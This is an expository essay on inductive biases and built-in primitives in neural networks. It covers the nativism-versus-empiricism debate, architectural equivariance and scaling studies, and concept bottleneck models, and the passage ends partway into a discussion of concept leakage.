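# Built-in primitive concepts and inductive biases in learned AI systems

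## What does it mean for a concept or a bias to be built in?

An AI system's built-in biases and primitive concepts are the tendencies and representations that its designers fix or favour, rather than those it learns from data. Machine-learning researchers study them because they help determine how a system behaves in new situations. Long before machine learning, philosophers and psychologists were debating a similar question about how much of the human mind is present from the start and how much comes from experience.

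Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. For example, photographs that show fur might move one layer's activations further in a particular direction than photographs that don't.

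The weights' starting values, usually random, are called the initialisation. Training then needs data and an objective, a formula that scores the network's outputs. For a simple image classifier, the data are pictures that people have labelled "cat" or "non-cat". A procedure called the optimiser compares the outputs with the labels, works out which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of pictures. Labels can also come from the data. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the text itself contains the correct answers.

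Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that this sort of learning from graded correction drives a surprisingly wide range of systems, from language models to game-playing programs. Rothschild correctly notes that deep networks start with virtually no information about their tasks, but they can still have strong tendencies. Two untrained networks with equally little information can learn quite different things from the same data.

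### Choosing between rules that fit equally well

The standard name for such a tendency is inductive bias. In a 1980 definition that Gordon and desJardins quote, Tom Mitchell described bias as anything other than "strict consistency with the instances" that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another. The word is not a criticism here. A small example shows why every learner needs some bias.

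Suppose a system receives three inputs, each either 0 or 1, and must answer 0 or 1. There are eight possible combinations of inputs. A complete rule gives one of two answers for each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules (mathematicians call them Boolean functions). Now give the learner the right answers for six of the eight combinations. Say that 000, 001 and 010 get the answer 0, while 100, 101 and 111 get the answer 1. The learner has not seen 011 or 110. Four of the 256 rules still fit everything it knows:

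| Rule: answer 1 when... | Answer for 011 | Answer for 110 |
|---|---|---|
| the first input is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the first input is 1, or both the others are | 1 | 1 |
| the first input is 1, unless the second is 1 and the third is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the second input is 0 and the first is 1, or the second and third are both 1 | 1 | 0 |

In each column, two of the four rules give one answer and two give the other, and the six labels provide no reason to prefer either. Whatever pair of answers the learner gives, both are right under one rule, only one is right under two rules, and neither is right under the remaining rule. Averaged over the four rules, the learner gets half its answers right, the same as it would expect from tossing a coin.

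Most people would pick the first rule in the table because it depends on only one input. This preference is a soft bias, meaning that data can override it. If the answer for 011 turns out to be 1, a learner that prefers simple rules switches to the next simplest one. In a neural network, soft biases come from the initial weights, the objective, the optimiser or earlier training.

A different learner might be unable to express any rule in which switching an input from 0 to 1 switches the answer from 1 to 0. That leaves only 20 of the 256 rules. Since the answer for 100 is already 1, this learner must also answer 1 for 110, even without seeing an example of it. This is a hard bias, a restriction that the architecture imposes whatever values the weights take. The restriction doesn't determine the answer for 011. If the true answer for 110 is 0, no amount of data will correct the learner's answer.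 Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) raised this problem. A learner with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. They proposed a way for programs to extend their own language.

Gordon and desJardins make a related distinction between representational bias, which limits the rules a learner can express, and procedural bias, which affects how it searches among them.

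The tie in the table is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in 1996. All learners do equally well on cases they have not seen when their performance is averaged over every possible rule, with each rule counted equally. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, takes the theorem to show that every system must start with some learning algorithm, and that different algorithms suit different problems.

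Both conclusions hold, but the theorem has less bearing on practice than people sometimes suppose. Counting all rules equally amounts to assuming that the answers for unseen cases are random and unrelated to the answers for seen ones. In real problems they are related. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and what was true of yesterday's patients is usually informative about today's. The theorem rules out a learner with no bias and a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but it leaves open whether one modest and very general bias might serve for nearly everything people want a machine to learn.

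### Where a designer can act

The most direct place to put a bias is the architecture, the layout of layers and connections. Convolution, a design common in image recognition, applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A designer can also choose the initial weights, by setting the range of the random numbers or by copying weights from a network already trained on something else. The objective can include a penalty, for instance on large weights, that steers the optimiser towards some solutions. Labels also affect what a network learns to detect, so sorting animal photographs by species has a different effect from sorting the same photographs by whether the animal is asleep. Finally, a designer can choose the order of the data, for example by putting easy examples first.

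The number of layers, what the input and output units stand for, the learning rate and the number of examples are all chosen before learning begins. Designers make most of these choices without thinking of them as claims about what a mind needs at the start, which Marcus complains about at some length. They rarely defend any of the choices on principle.

Some of the things designers build into a system are called primitives. A primitive is a representation or operation that the system uses to build others and does not itself build from simpler ones. But people apply the word to very different kinds of things. Some are operations, such as addition and attention (the step in which a language model mixes information from other words into its representation of each word). Others are input formats, such as spatial coordinates and tokens (the fragments of words that a language model receives).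 Others are concepts, such as object, number and agent, which are representations that sort things into kinds and that a system can reuse in many judgements.

A built-in operation or format is easy to mistake for a built-in concept. Every neural network adds, but that doesn't imply that any of them has the concept of number. A robot that receives a cup's coordinates has a convenient format for positions, but nothing in the format specifies that the cup still exists when a box hides it.

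Primitives matter because of what a system can build from them. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025), a paper on the origins of human concepts, describes a model by Siskind in which the learner starts with CAUSE, UP, DOWN, GO and ON and builds hypotheses by combining them. The set of all these combinations is the compositional closure of the primitives, and the learner cannot consider anything outside it. This is a severe limit if the primitives are poorly chosen, but a closure can be enormous. The operations "and" and "not" can build all 256 rules in the earlier example. A learner with those two primitives can express every one of those rules, but it is still biased if it tries short combinations first, because the choice of primitives determines which rules are short.

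### How much to build in

Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote the 2018 paper to dispute DeepMind's claim that its program AlphaGo Zero had mastered the board game Go "without human knowledge", starting from a blank slate. He proposes treating cognition as a function of four variables, f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero.

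AlphaGo Zero had a lot built in. Its programmers gave it the rules of Go, the structure of the board, and convolutional layers with settings suited to the game. They also gave it Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on how they turn out. Because a Go position means the same after rotation or reflection, they wrote a sampling routine that used this symmetry. DeepMind left that routine out when it moved on to chess, where rotation does change the position. Presumably, a person who knew both games made that decision.

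This argument convincingly rebuts the blank-slate claim. Marcus also argues that the extra structure explains part of AlphaGo's success, but his case for this is weaker. He compares AlphaGo with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no tree search and received only the pixels, the score and the available joystick moves. He assumes that the Atari system could not have reached the top level at Go, and guesses that DeepMind tried it and did not report the failure. He acknowledges this weakness, and notes that nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems.

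Marcus offers ten candidates for what else should be built in. Some are computational, such as operations over variables and the distinction between a type and its individual instances. Others are conceptual and come from Elizabeth Spelke's research on infants: objects, causality, sets, places and paths. Marcus later regretted leaving out time. In a debate in October 2017, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, denied that any of the ten had to be innate. Marcus finds this odd because LeCun invented convolutional networks and had once written that generalisation improves as built-in knowledge increases. LeCun's two positions may be compatible, though, because convolution is a bias about where patterns occur, and a person can support building it in without wanting to build in the concept of an object.

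Marcus also argues, independently of AlphaGo, that it may be safer for a creature to be born with an ability than to learn it, even if it could learn it. A baby ibex on a cliff has few chances to learn from falls because a fall could kill it. Similarly, a robot might as well be able to walk when it leaves the factory.

In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) thinks Marcus is arguing against the wrong opponent. Buckner points out that a completely structureless mind would learn no more than a slab of rock does, and that nearly all influential empiricists knew this. Quine remarked that even the behaviourists "knowingly and cheerfully" relied on innate mechanisms. Buckner defends an empiricism that allows general learning capacities but does without innate theories and concepts. Buckner would like to settle the matter by having some teams program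 abstract knowledge into their systems by hand while others supply only general learning capacities, and then comparing the results.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that the same pattern has occurred several times in the history of AI. Researchers who build in their own knowledge of a domain gain in the short term, but in the long run only methods that make use of growing computation matter. His first example is chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997.

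Sutton and Marcus describe the same kind of program, but Sutton treats search as a model example of a general method, while Marcus counts it as innate machinery. Marcus even sees it as some support for the view, which he shares with Noam Chomsky, that children need inborn means of handling tree structures to learn a language. AlphaGo can't be used to settle their disagreement until they agree on whether including a general-purpose procedure counts as building something in.

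Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, calls a system nativist if its initial state has domain-specific features, and empiricist if its initial state has only domain-general ones. This definition gives a mixed verdict on AlphaGo Zero, which seems correct, since the rules and symmetries of Go are highly domain-specific while tree search works for many games. The definition also blocks an argument, reported in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024), that language models vindicate rationalism because they need built-in biases to work at all. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner needs some bias to generalize, so that test would count every learner as rationalist.

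Long then separates two questions that participants often treat as one. The first is whether nativism is the only possible route to human-level AI, and Long says it clearly is not. The usual arguments for necessity adapt the "poverty of the stimulus", the claim that a child hears and sees too little to learn what it ends up knowing, but AI systems often have far more data than a child. There is also some reason to doubt the claim about children. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) notes that models trained on human-like quantities of text learn complex features of syntax that researchers once took as evidence for innate structure.

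Long also argues that programmers don't have to write concepts in, because evolution produced human minds without a programmer. In 2018, Marcus had rejected the related idea that evolution is just slow learning, because it stretches "learning" to cover everything. The two points are compatible, since evolution may show that no designer has to supply domain-specific knowledge even if the creatures it produces are born with plenty of it.

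The other question is practical, and Long's answer is less absolute. Long sees advantages both in encoding machinery directly and in learning or evolving it, but thinks that over the past decade empiricist methods have looked like the better path to greater capability. Grimmer proposes using simulated evolution, rather than either camp's judgment, to select the starting state from which networks learn. The process favours starting states that lead to fast learning, and any innate structure arises without hand-coding.

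### Which meanings of "innate" fit a machine

Marcus applies "innate" to both people and programs, and uses it to mean "acquired independently of learning", but the word has many other definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports that Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson counted twenty-six and found obvious faults in all but eight. Some, such as the definition of an innate trait as a Darwinian adaptation, do not apply to neural networks. Another defines innate traits as genetically specified, and one could extend it to programs by treating source code as a genome. The usual objection is that genes specify the order of amino acids in proteins rather than traits. It also applies to a neural network, because the code specifies multiplications rather than what the trained network will recognise.

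Defining "built in" as "not learned" is easy to apply to AI systems, but the definition is too broad. Richard Samuels, who builds an account of innateness around it, had to find a way to exclude Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Gage neither learned his new traits nor was born with them. The same problem arises when an engineer edits a trained network's weights by hand, which can also produce traits that were neither learned nor present at the start.

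Elliott Sober suggests that a trait is innate if it emerges across a range of environments. This is easier to test in machines than in animals, because a researcher can train the same architecture from scratch on many datasets and see which traits always appear. But a learned trait can also appear in every environment. In the standard counterexample, everyone comes to believe that water quenches thirst because water does so everywhere. Networks may likewise share a feature only because all their training sets contain it.

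Ariew prefers to speak of canalization, the degree to which development reliably reaches a given end state despite disturbances. Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery reply that disturbances don't fall on a single scale. For example, cowbird song is relatively insensitive to the songs of other males but quite sensitive to courtship with females. Similarly, a network feature could be stable when the random starting weights change but fragile when the data change.

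Muhammad Ali Khalidi defines a capacity as innate if an impoverished input is enough to trigger it. Khalidi admits that the gap between input and output is hard to measure. The developer of an AI system can at least keep a full record of its input, which psychologists don't have for a child.

The closest fit is a definition by Gualtiero Piccinini and Robert Northcott. In The Brains Blog's *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution*, Piccinini explains that a trait is innate if it is present in an organism at its origin or results from what was present then, and that innateness is a matter of degree. For a network, the natural counterpart to an origin is the start of training, when researchers can save a copy of the weights. They have nothing comparable for infants, and *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) stresses how hard it is to tell a baby's innate knowledge from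 knowledge acquired very early through general learning mechanisms.

The definition fits neural networks imperfectly, however. Many networks go through several rounds of training, and what they learn in one round is part of the starting state for the next. A company that adapts somebody else's language model, for example, starts with weights that already contain learned knowledge. The definition also covers only what is inside the organism at its origin, whereas a designer can influence a network from outside through the objective, the labels and the order of the data. When a designer introduces a bias by carefully choosing training examples, the network still learns that bias from experience.

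Some philosophers would drop the word "innate" from science, and Bateson advised saying what one means even if it takes more space. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, disagrees and thinks one can ask what is innate without a settled definition, just as one can ask what people know without a theory of knowledge. That may be sensible for organisms, but Bateson's advice is easy to follow for machines because the facts are on record. Calling a bias "built in" is informative once the speaker adds at which stage of training it was present, where the designer put it, and whether data can override it.

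## Can an architecture guarantee a bias, and does it still help at scale?

An architecture can guarantee certain biases exactly, and the best-understood ones concern symmetry. A symmetry is a change that leaves some property of a thing unchanged. Moving a cat within a photograph doesn't change what animal it is, and rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. A designer can build a known symmetry into the layers as a hard bias, or use a more general network and let it learn the symmetry from examples.

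The technical name for respecting a symmetry is equivariance. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, call a network f equivariant to a group of transformations if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in the group. In words, transforming the input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then transforming its output. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change at all. A network that labels a photograph "cat" should be invariant to shifts, because the label has no position. A network that draws an outline around the cat should be equivariant, because the outline should move with the cat.

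### Convolution, worked by hand

Convolution is the standard way to build in equivariance to shifts. Take a row of four numbers instead of a picture, and let each output be twice the input at the same position plus the input one place to the left:

y(i) = 2x(i) + x(i − 1)

The convolution is "circular", meaning that the left neighbour of the first number is the last number. The input x = (1,0,0,0) gives the output (2,1,0,0). Shifting the input one place to the right, to (0,1,0,0), also shifts the output one place to the right, to (0,2,1,0).

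The same thing happens for any input and any pair of weights. Write a and b for the weights and S for the shift, so that (Sx)(i) = x(i − 1). The output at position i for the shifted input is then

a·(Sx)(i) + b·(Sx)(i − 1) = a·x(i − 1) + b·x(i − 2) = y(i − 1) = (Sy)(i).

This derivation holds for any values of a and b, so training can change them without breaking the guarantee. Stacking layers also preserves it, because if f and h are both equivariant, then f(h(g·x)) = f(g·h(x)) = g·f(h(x)).

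A dense layer, which connects every input to every output, would have 4 × 4 = 16 free weights here. The convolution is a dense layer in which the designer has set eight weights to zero, forced four to equal a, and forced the other four to equal b, leaving two free weights. Equivariance alone, which requires the layer to commute with shifts, would leave four, one for each possible distance between input and output. The drop from four to two comes from also assuming that each output depends only on nearby inputs.

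Image networks usually discard some outputs between layers to save computation, and this downsampling can break the guarantee. Suppose the network keeps only the first and third outputs. The original input now gives (2,0) and the shifted input gives (0,1). No shift turns one into the other. If a final layer adds up the outputs to get a score, the full rows both add up to 3, but the shortened rows add up to 2 and 1. A classifier's score can therefore change when a photograph shifts by one pixel. A weaker guarantee still holds, because shifting the input by two places gives (0,2), a shifted copy of (2,0).

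Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, measured how well real networks preserve this sort of structure. Their equivariance score is high when a linear map can recover a layer's response to a transformed picture from its response to the original. In ResNet-18, a common convolutional classifier, the score was about 0.95 in the early layers and lower in deeper ones. The transformations included slight rotations and changes of size, and convolution does not guarantee equivariance to either, so downsampling is not the only possible cause of the decline. Training on transformed pictures raised the score in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62.

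### Rotations and AlphaFold

The same equation applies to rotations in three dimensions. A network that predicts the forces between atoms should rotate its forces when the molecule rotates. For two atoms at positions p and q, the network can compute any number s from the distance between them and predict the force s·(q − p) on the first atom. Rotating the molecule doesn't change the distance, so s stays the same, while the arrow from p to q rotates and the force rotates with it. With more atoms, the network can add up several arrows, each multiplied by a number that rotation doesn't affect. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that every vector-valued function of vectors that respects rotations and reflections can be written this way, so using this form doesn't rule out any such function.

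Another method gives each atom its own set of axes, called a frame, which the network computes from the positions of neighbouring atoms. The frames rotate with the molecule, so measurements taken relative to them don't change. An ordinary network can process these measurements, and a last step rotates the output back to the original orientation.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, attached a frame to each amino acid to record its position and orientation. The part of the network that built the structure worked with positions relative to these frames, so rotating the whole protein only rotated the predicted shape. AlphaFold 2 also had triangle layers, which updated the network's information about each pair of amino acids using the pairs that each of them formed with a third. These layers suit distances because any three points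 form a triangle, but the bias is soft because nothing in the layers forces the distances to be consistent.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) kept triangle layers but no longer built rotational symmetry into the part that produces the structure. That part is an ordinary network that works directly with the atoms' coordinates. It uses diffusion, starting with atoms in random positions and removing the randomness in many small steps. Its training procedure rotates the structures at random, a technique called data augmentation, so the network learns to handle all orientations alike. This replaces a hard bias with a soft one that comes from the training data.

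AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without a built-in guarantee about rotations. It doesn't show that removing the guarantee improved anything, because its designers changed much else at the same time. *Proteína* (Geffner, Didi et al., 2025) adds that AlphaFold 3 relies on rich information from amino-acid sequences, which have no orientation.

Geffner and colleagues' own program is a better test because it generates new protein backbones without any sequence as input. They centred the training proteins, rotated them at random and used a transformer, the attention-based architecture behind most language models, which doesn't guarantee rotational equivariance. They trained one version on the same 588,318 structures as Genie2, an equivariant competitor. The standard measure uses other programs to check whether some amino-acid sequence would fold into the generated shape. By that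 measure, 96.4% of this version's backbones were usable, compared with 95.2% of Genie2's, and they were also more varied. But the networks were much larger than earlier protein generators, so the result doesn't separate the effect of dropping equivariance from the effect of size. A simpler architecture may have made the larger size practical, which would be an indirect argument for dropping equivariance.

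### What the guarantee covers

An equivariance guarantee constrains how a network's outputs relate to each other, but the outputs can still be wrong. If an equivariant network predicts the wrong shape for a protein, it predicts the same wrong shape, rotated to match, for every orientation of the input. A network with random weights or one that always outputs zero can satisfy the equation perfectly. The guarantee also doesn't provide any named concept. No variable in a convolutional layer stands for "position" or "same object", so the network has no such concept to reuse in an unrelated judgement.

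An architectural guarantee applies to every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, and further training cannot remove it. When a network instead learns a symmetry from rotated examples, tests show only how well it respects that symmetry on the examples tested.

But the guarantee depends on the designer describing the problem correctly. For example, a scene with gravity isn't symmetrical under rotation, because objects fall down. In their experiments on colliding objects, Brehmer and colleagues therefore made the direction of gravity part of the input and rotated it along with the scene. Without that input, an equivariant network could not have determined which way was down.

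A similar problem arises when orientation carries information. A classifier that is invariant to all rotations must give 6 and 9 the same label if the 9 is an upside-down 6. This is another case of Utgoff and Mitchell's problem of the inexpressible concept. In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard rotation-invariant model can't represent a task whose answer depends on an object's orientation relative to some standard pose. Their remedy, supplying the standard pose as an extra input, consistently improved performance in their experiments.

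### The bitter lesson as a prediction

Sutton's "bitter lesson", that computation eventually beats built-in knowledge, is a claim about the history of AI. To test it on symmetry, one has to turn it into a prediction about curves. Researchers measure a network's error on new examples, called the loss, at many sizes of training budget. The loss often falls roughly as a power law,

L = F / C^γ,

where C is the amount of computation, F is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. If building in a symmetry only lowers F, the network has the same proportional advantage at every budget. If it raises γ, the advantage grows with the budget. Sutton's lesson suggests that the unconstrained network should have the higher exponent, so that it starts behind and eventually overtakes.

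A defender of Sutton could object to this reading because an equivariant network, unlike the hand-written chess knowledge he had in mind, learns from data and improves with more computation. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) read the lesson the same way in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, and this is the version that matters to someone choosing an architecture.

Brehmer and colleagues ran the test on simulated collisions. Each scene contained between three and ten rigid objects, with surfaces made of triangles. The networks received the positions of all the triangles at two moments and had to predict them at the next. One network was a standard transformer, and the other was a transformer modified to be equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. The researchers gave both the same budgets, from 10^16 to 10^19 floating-point operations (single additions or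 multiplications), and tried several network sizes at each budget. These were the fitted curves for the best achievable loss:

- standard transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's loss was lower by a factor of about two throughout, and the safer interpretation is that this advantage was roughly constant over the range tested. By the central estimates, the ratio of the losses falls slowly, from about 2.3 at the smallest compute budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the curves would cross near 10^27 operations. But the data can't support the conclusion that the advantage disappears with scale, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap heavily and the crossing point is eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

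The standard transformer also had built-in structure. It treated the triangles as an unordered set, so the order in which they were listed made no difference. Half of its attention heads, the units that mix information between triangles, worked only within a single object. A final step averaged the predicted motion over each object and moved the whole object rigidly, so the network could not predict that a cube would bend. Both networks had these features, so the experiment isolates the value of adding one symmetry to a network that already has a large amount of built-in structure.

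In a separate set of runs at a fixed budget, the researchers varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant network's lead widened when examples were scarce. Augmenting the data with random rotations closed this gap. After thousands of passes through a small dataset, with fresh rotations each time, the standard transformer used its data as efficiently as the equivariant network. When every example appeared only once, the rotations made no difference and the equivariant network kept its advantage, so augmentation didn't make up for limited computation in this experiment.

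Brehmer and colleagues defined "same budget" by the number of operations the networks need in theory. Two networks with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time, partly because the equivariant network's many small operations used the hardware poorly. On the fitted curve, ten times more computation would cut the standard transformer's loss by a factor of about 1.85, so a tenfold difference in speed would cancel nearly all of the equivariant network's advantage. The researchers think better software could narrow the difference in speed, and they are right to leave open which network is more efficient in real use.

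### A case where the advantage grows

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared a network with no rotational constraint to three that respect rotations in different ways. They trained the networks on 34 million examples to predict energies and forces in molecules. All four use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly receives numbers from its neighbours and updates its own.

| Network | Treatment of rotations | Exponent γ | Loss divided by, for ten times the computation |
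|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none built in | 0.142 | 1.4 |
| EGNN | built in, using ordinary vectors | 0.173 | 1.5 |
| GemNet-OC | built in, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 1.8 |
| eSEN | built in, using more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 2.5 |

(The last column is calculated from the exponents.) Over a thousandfold increase in computation, these exponents would divide the unconstrained network's loss by about 2.7 and eSEN's by about 16, which is the opposite of what the bitter lesson predicts. The ranking was the same when the researchers measured actual training time, so the result holds even though equivariant networks are slow.

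Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers shouldn't leave models to discover symmetry. I think the table supports a narrower conclusion, given where the differences appear.

All three constrained networks respect rotations, but their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The gap between the unconstrained network (0.142) and the simplest constrained one (0.173) is much smaller. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from richer geometric features, not from the guarantee alone. Giving more detailed geometric features to eSEN, which was already equivariant, also raised its exponent.

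The researchers also tried to teach the symmetry through the objective, by adding a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. Each training step then took about six times as much computation, but the exponent for computation didn't change. Random rotations did help when the unconstrained network made 100 passes through 1% of the data. Without them, it began to memorise its examples and stopped following the power law, and adding them returned it to an exponent of about 0.14, still far below eSEN's.

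### Measuring a learned symmetry

If unconstrained networks scale worse, the reason may be that they never learn the symmetry properly. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* by measuring equivariance error. They rotate a molecule at random, run the network, and rotate its prediction back. An equivariant network gives the same answer every time, while other networks' answers scatter around an average. The equivariance error is the amount of scatter.

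Suppose the correct value of a force is 2, and the network's answers after two rotations are 4 and 6. The squared errors are 4 and 16, so the average loss is 10. The average answer is 5, which has a squared error of 9. Each answer is 1 away from this average, so the scatter contributes 1. The loss splits exactly into 9 + 1, and 10% of it comes from the failure to respect rotations. The same split works for any number of rotations when the loss is a mean squared error.

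Shen and colleagues applied this to three networks for molecular tasks, and the share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which often took only minutes. The speed barely depended on the size of the network or the dataset. In the force-prediction task, the drop occurred with only 500 training molecules. The researchers attribute the rapid drop to the error surface for equivariance, which was much smoother than the surface for the main task.

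However, the force-prediction network's internal features were already invariant to rotation, so it only had to learn to make three sets of weights in its last layer equal. The other two networks began further from equivariance, so they provide better evidence. One of them, VoxMol, cleans up noisy three-dimensional images of molecules. The share of its loss that came from equivariance error fell from about 80% to about 2%, then rose to between 5% and 10%, mainly because the equivariance error levelled off while the rest of the loss kept shrinking.

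VoxMol also shows that you can't infer what a network represents internally from the symmetry of its outputs. Its outputs respected rotational symmetry, but rotating a molecule changed the model's internal representation almost as much as replacing the molecule with a different one.

These low percentages measure how much loss would disappear if one averaged the trained network's answers over all rotations. A different network, with the symmetry built in from the start, might learn the main task better, so a built-in guarantee could improve the loss by more than 2% or so. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh in effect tried the averaging. It lowered the unconstrained network's loss by a constant factor, but the benefit soon levelled off and the exponent stayed the same. So a network can learn a symmetry in minutes and still improve more slowly than an equivariant network for the rest of training.

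### Some symmetries are easier to learn than others

Rotation may also be an unusually easy case. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained small transformers to classify shapes made of points, using a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. They measured invariance by comparing each network's class probabilities before and after a transformation. The transformers quickly learned to ignore rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of size, all of which preserve angles. Combinations of these were harder to learn. For stretching and shearing, which change angles, the networks needed many more copies and were still less accurate and less consistent.

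The invariance seems to come from the transformer itself. Attention compares points by multiplying their coordinates and adding the products, and this sum can stay the same when all the points rotate. In networks trained on rotated shapes, the attention pattern stayed almost unchanged under rotation. For shifts, attention tended to settle on a single landmark point, and the network appeared to subtract that point's position from the others, leaving relative positions. For changes of size, much of the invariance came from the transformer's normalisation step, which rescales each set of activations to a standard spread. These mechanisms are plausible, but the researchers haven't yet intervened on them to confirm that they cause the invariance.

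Even a plain transformer has soft biases that favour common spatial symmetries. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that some of the recent success of data augmentation may depend on the match between these biases and the symmetries in the data, so a designer shouldn't assume that random transformations will work as well for symmetries that these biases don't favour.

The evidence conflicts on whether learned symmetries extend beyond the training range. The small transformers handled larger transformations than they had trained on fairly well, but Vadgama and colleagues cite earlier work in which learned symmetries deteriorated quickly on unfamiliar data. An exact guarantee is most valuable when a system will meet inputs that its designers can't sample in advance.

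### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about computing time. Shen and colleagues propose weighing the loss an unconstrained network incurs from imperfect symmetry against the extra time an equivariant one takes to train. This trade-off explains why almost everyone builds in indifference to the order of a set, which a transformer has automatically when the designer leaves out information about order. Rotational invariance for a single number such as energy also adds little computation, since distances are quick to compute. People argue about full rotational equivariance, where reported slowdowns range from ten to a hundred times.

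Equivariant networks can be made faster, though. Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, used local frames to build exactly equivariant networks that ran four to five times faster than Equiformer, a widely used equivariant design. These networks were less accurate, with errors of about 19 to 21 units on one molecular energy, compared with 14 for Equiformer. Faster code may therefore overturn a conclusion against equivariance that is based on training time.

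The amount of data also affects how much equivariance helps, but not always in the expected direction. Brehmer and colleagues found the largest benefit when data were scarce. Gerhartz and colleagues found that an equivariant network improved faster as data increased, but with little data it had a higher error than its counterpart trained on random rotations. This is surprising, as they note, because an equivariant network doesn't need any data to learn the symmetry. Augmentation produces new examples on every pass through the data, so the number of passes may be part of the explanation.

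Studies also differ in what they compare. To avoid this problem, Vadgama and colleagues built one architecture in which they could switch constraints on and off. The more constrained versions did better when the constraint matched the geometry of the task. Enlarging the less constrained versions helped but didn't fully close the gap. This is good evidence that extra capacity doesn't automatically replace a correct bias, at least at the sizes they tried.

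The apparent conflict between the two scaling studies may also be partly due to the designs they compared. Brehmer and colleagues tested one equivariant design and found no clear change in the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found only a small change for their simplest equivariant design but a large one for eSEN. The tasks also differ. Modeling colliding objects requires detecting sudden contacts, where rotational equivariance is of limited help, whereas the forces in a molecule depend on fine details of how its atoms are arranged.

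On present evidence, the bitter lesson is wrong about rotational symmetry when networks are compared at equal theoretical computation. It is more useful as practical advice, because simple networks are easier to speed up and enlarge, and AlphaFold 3 and Proteína show how much this can achieve. The largest compute budget in the collision experiments was about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used, so simple networks could still overtake those with built-in symmetry at larger scales.

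## Can named human concepts be built into a network?

A built-in symmetry doesn't provide named concepts, but researchers have tried two ways of adding them to a network. One is to reserve a variable inside the network for each concept and train it to match labels that people understand. The other is to leave the variables unlabelled and control which weights store what the network learns about a topic, so that researchers know where that knowledge is and can delete it.

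### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It has two parts. A concept encoder takes an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, and gives every concept on a fixed list a score between 0 and 1. A label predictor then works out the answer y from those scores c alone:

x → c → y

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used this design to tell two species of sparrow apart with six concepts, including "striped chest", "white throat" and "crested head". The predictor is usually a weighted sum, so a user can see how much each concept contributed. The user can also correct the scores. If the encoder misses the stripes on a bird's chest, the user sets "striped chest" to 1 and the predictor recalculates the answer.

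Each training example needs both concept labels and the right answer. The concept loss penalises differences between the scores and the concept labels, while the prediction loss penalises wrong answers. A designer can train the encoder and the predictor independently, so that the predictor learns from the true concept labels. The designer can also train the encoder first and then train the predictor on its output, or train both at once on a weighted sum of the two losses.

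The architecture imposes a hard bias by connecting the predictor to the photograph only through the concept layer. The meaning of the concept scores is a soft bias, because only the concept loss and the labels tie the "striped chest" variable to stripes.

Those labels can be misleading. Bogani and colleagues used a collection of bird photographs whose labels describe each species rather than each photograph. A bird photographed from behind can be labelled "striped breast" even if its breast is hidden. An encoder can match that label only by recognising the species from something else, which reverses the order of reasoning the design is supposed to impose. Bogani and colleagues avoided this problem in their user study by choosing photographs that showed all six features and checking the labels by hand.

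### Information hidden in the decimals

Leakage is information that a concept variable carries but its label does not describe. Suppose species A and B both have striped chests, and "striped chest" is the only concept on the list. The correct score is 1 for both, so a predictor that receives correct scores can do no better than give each species a 50% probability.

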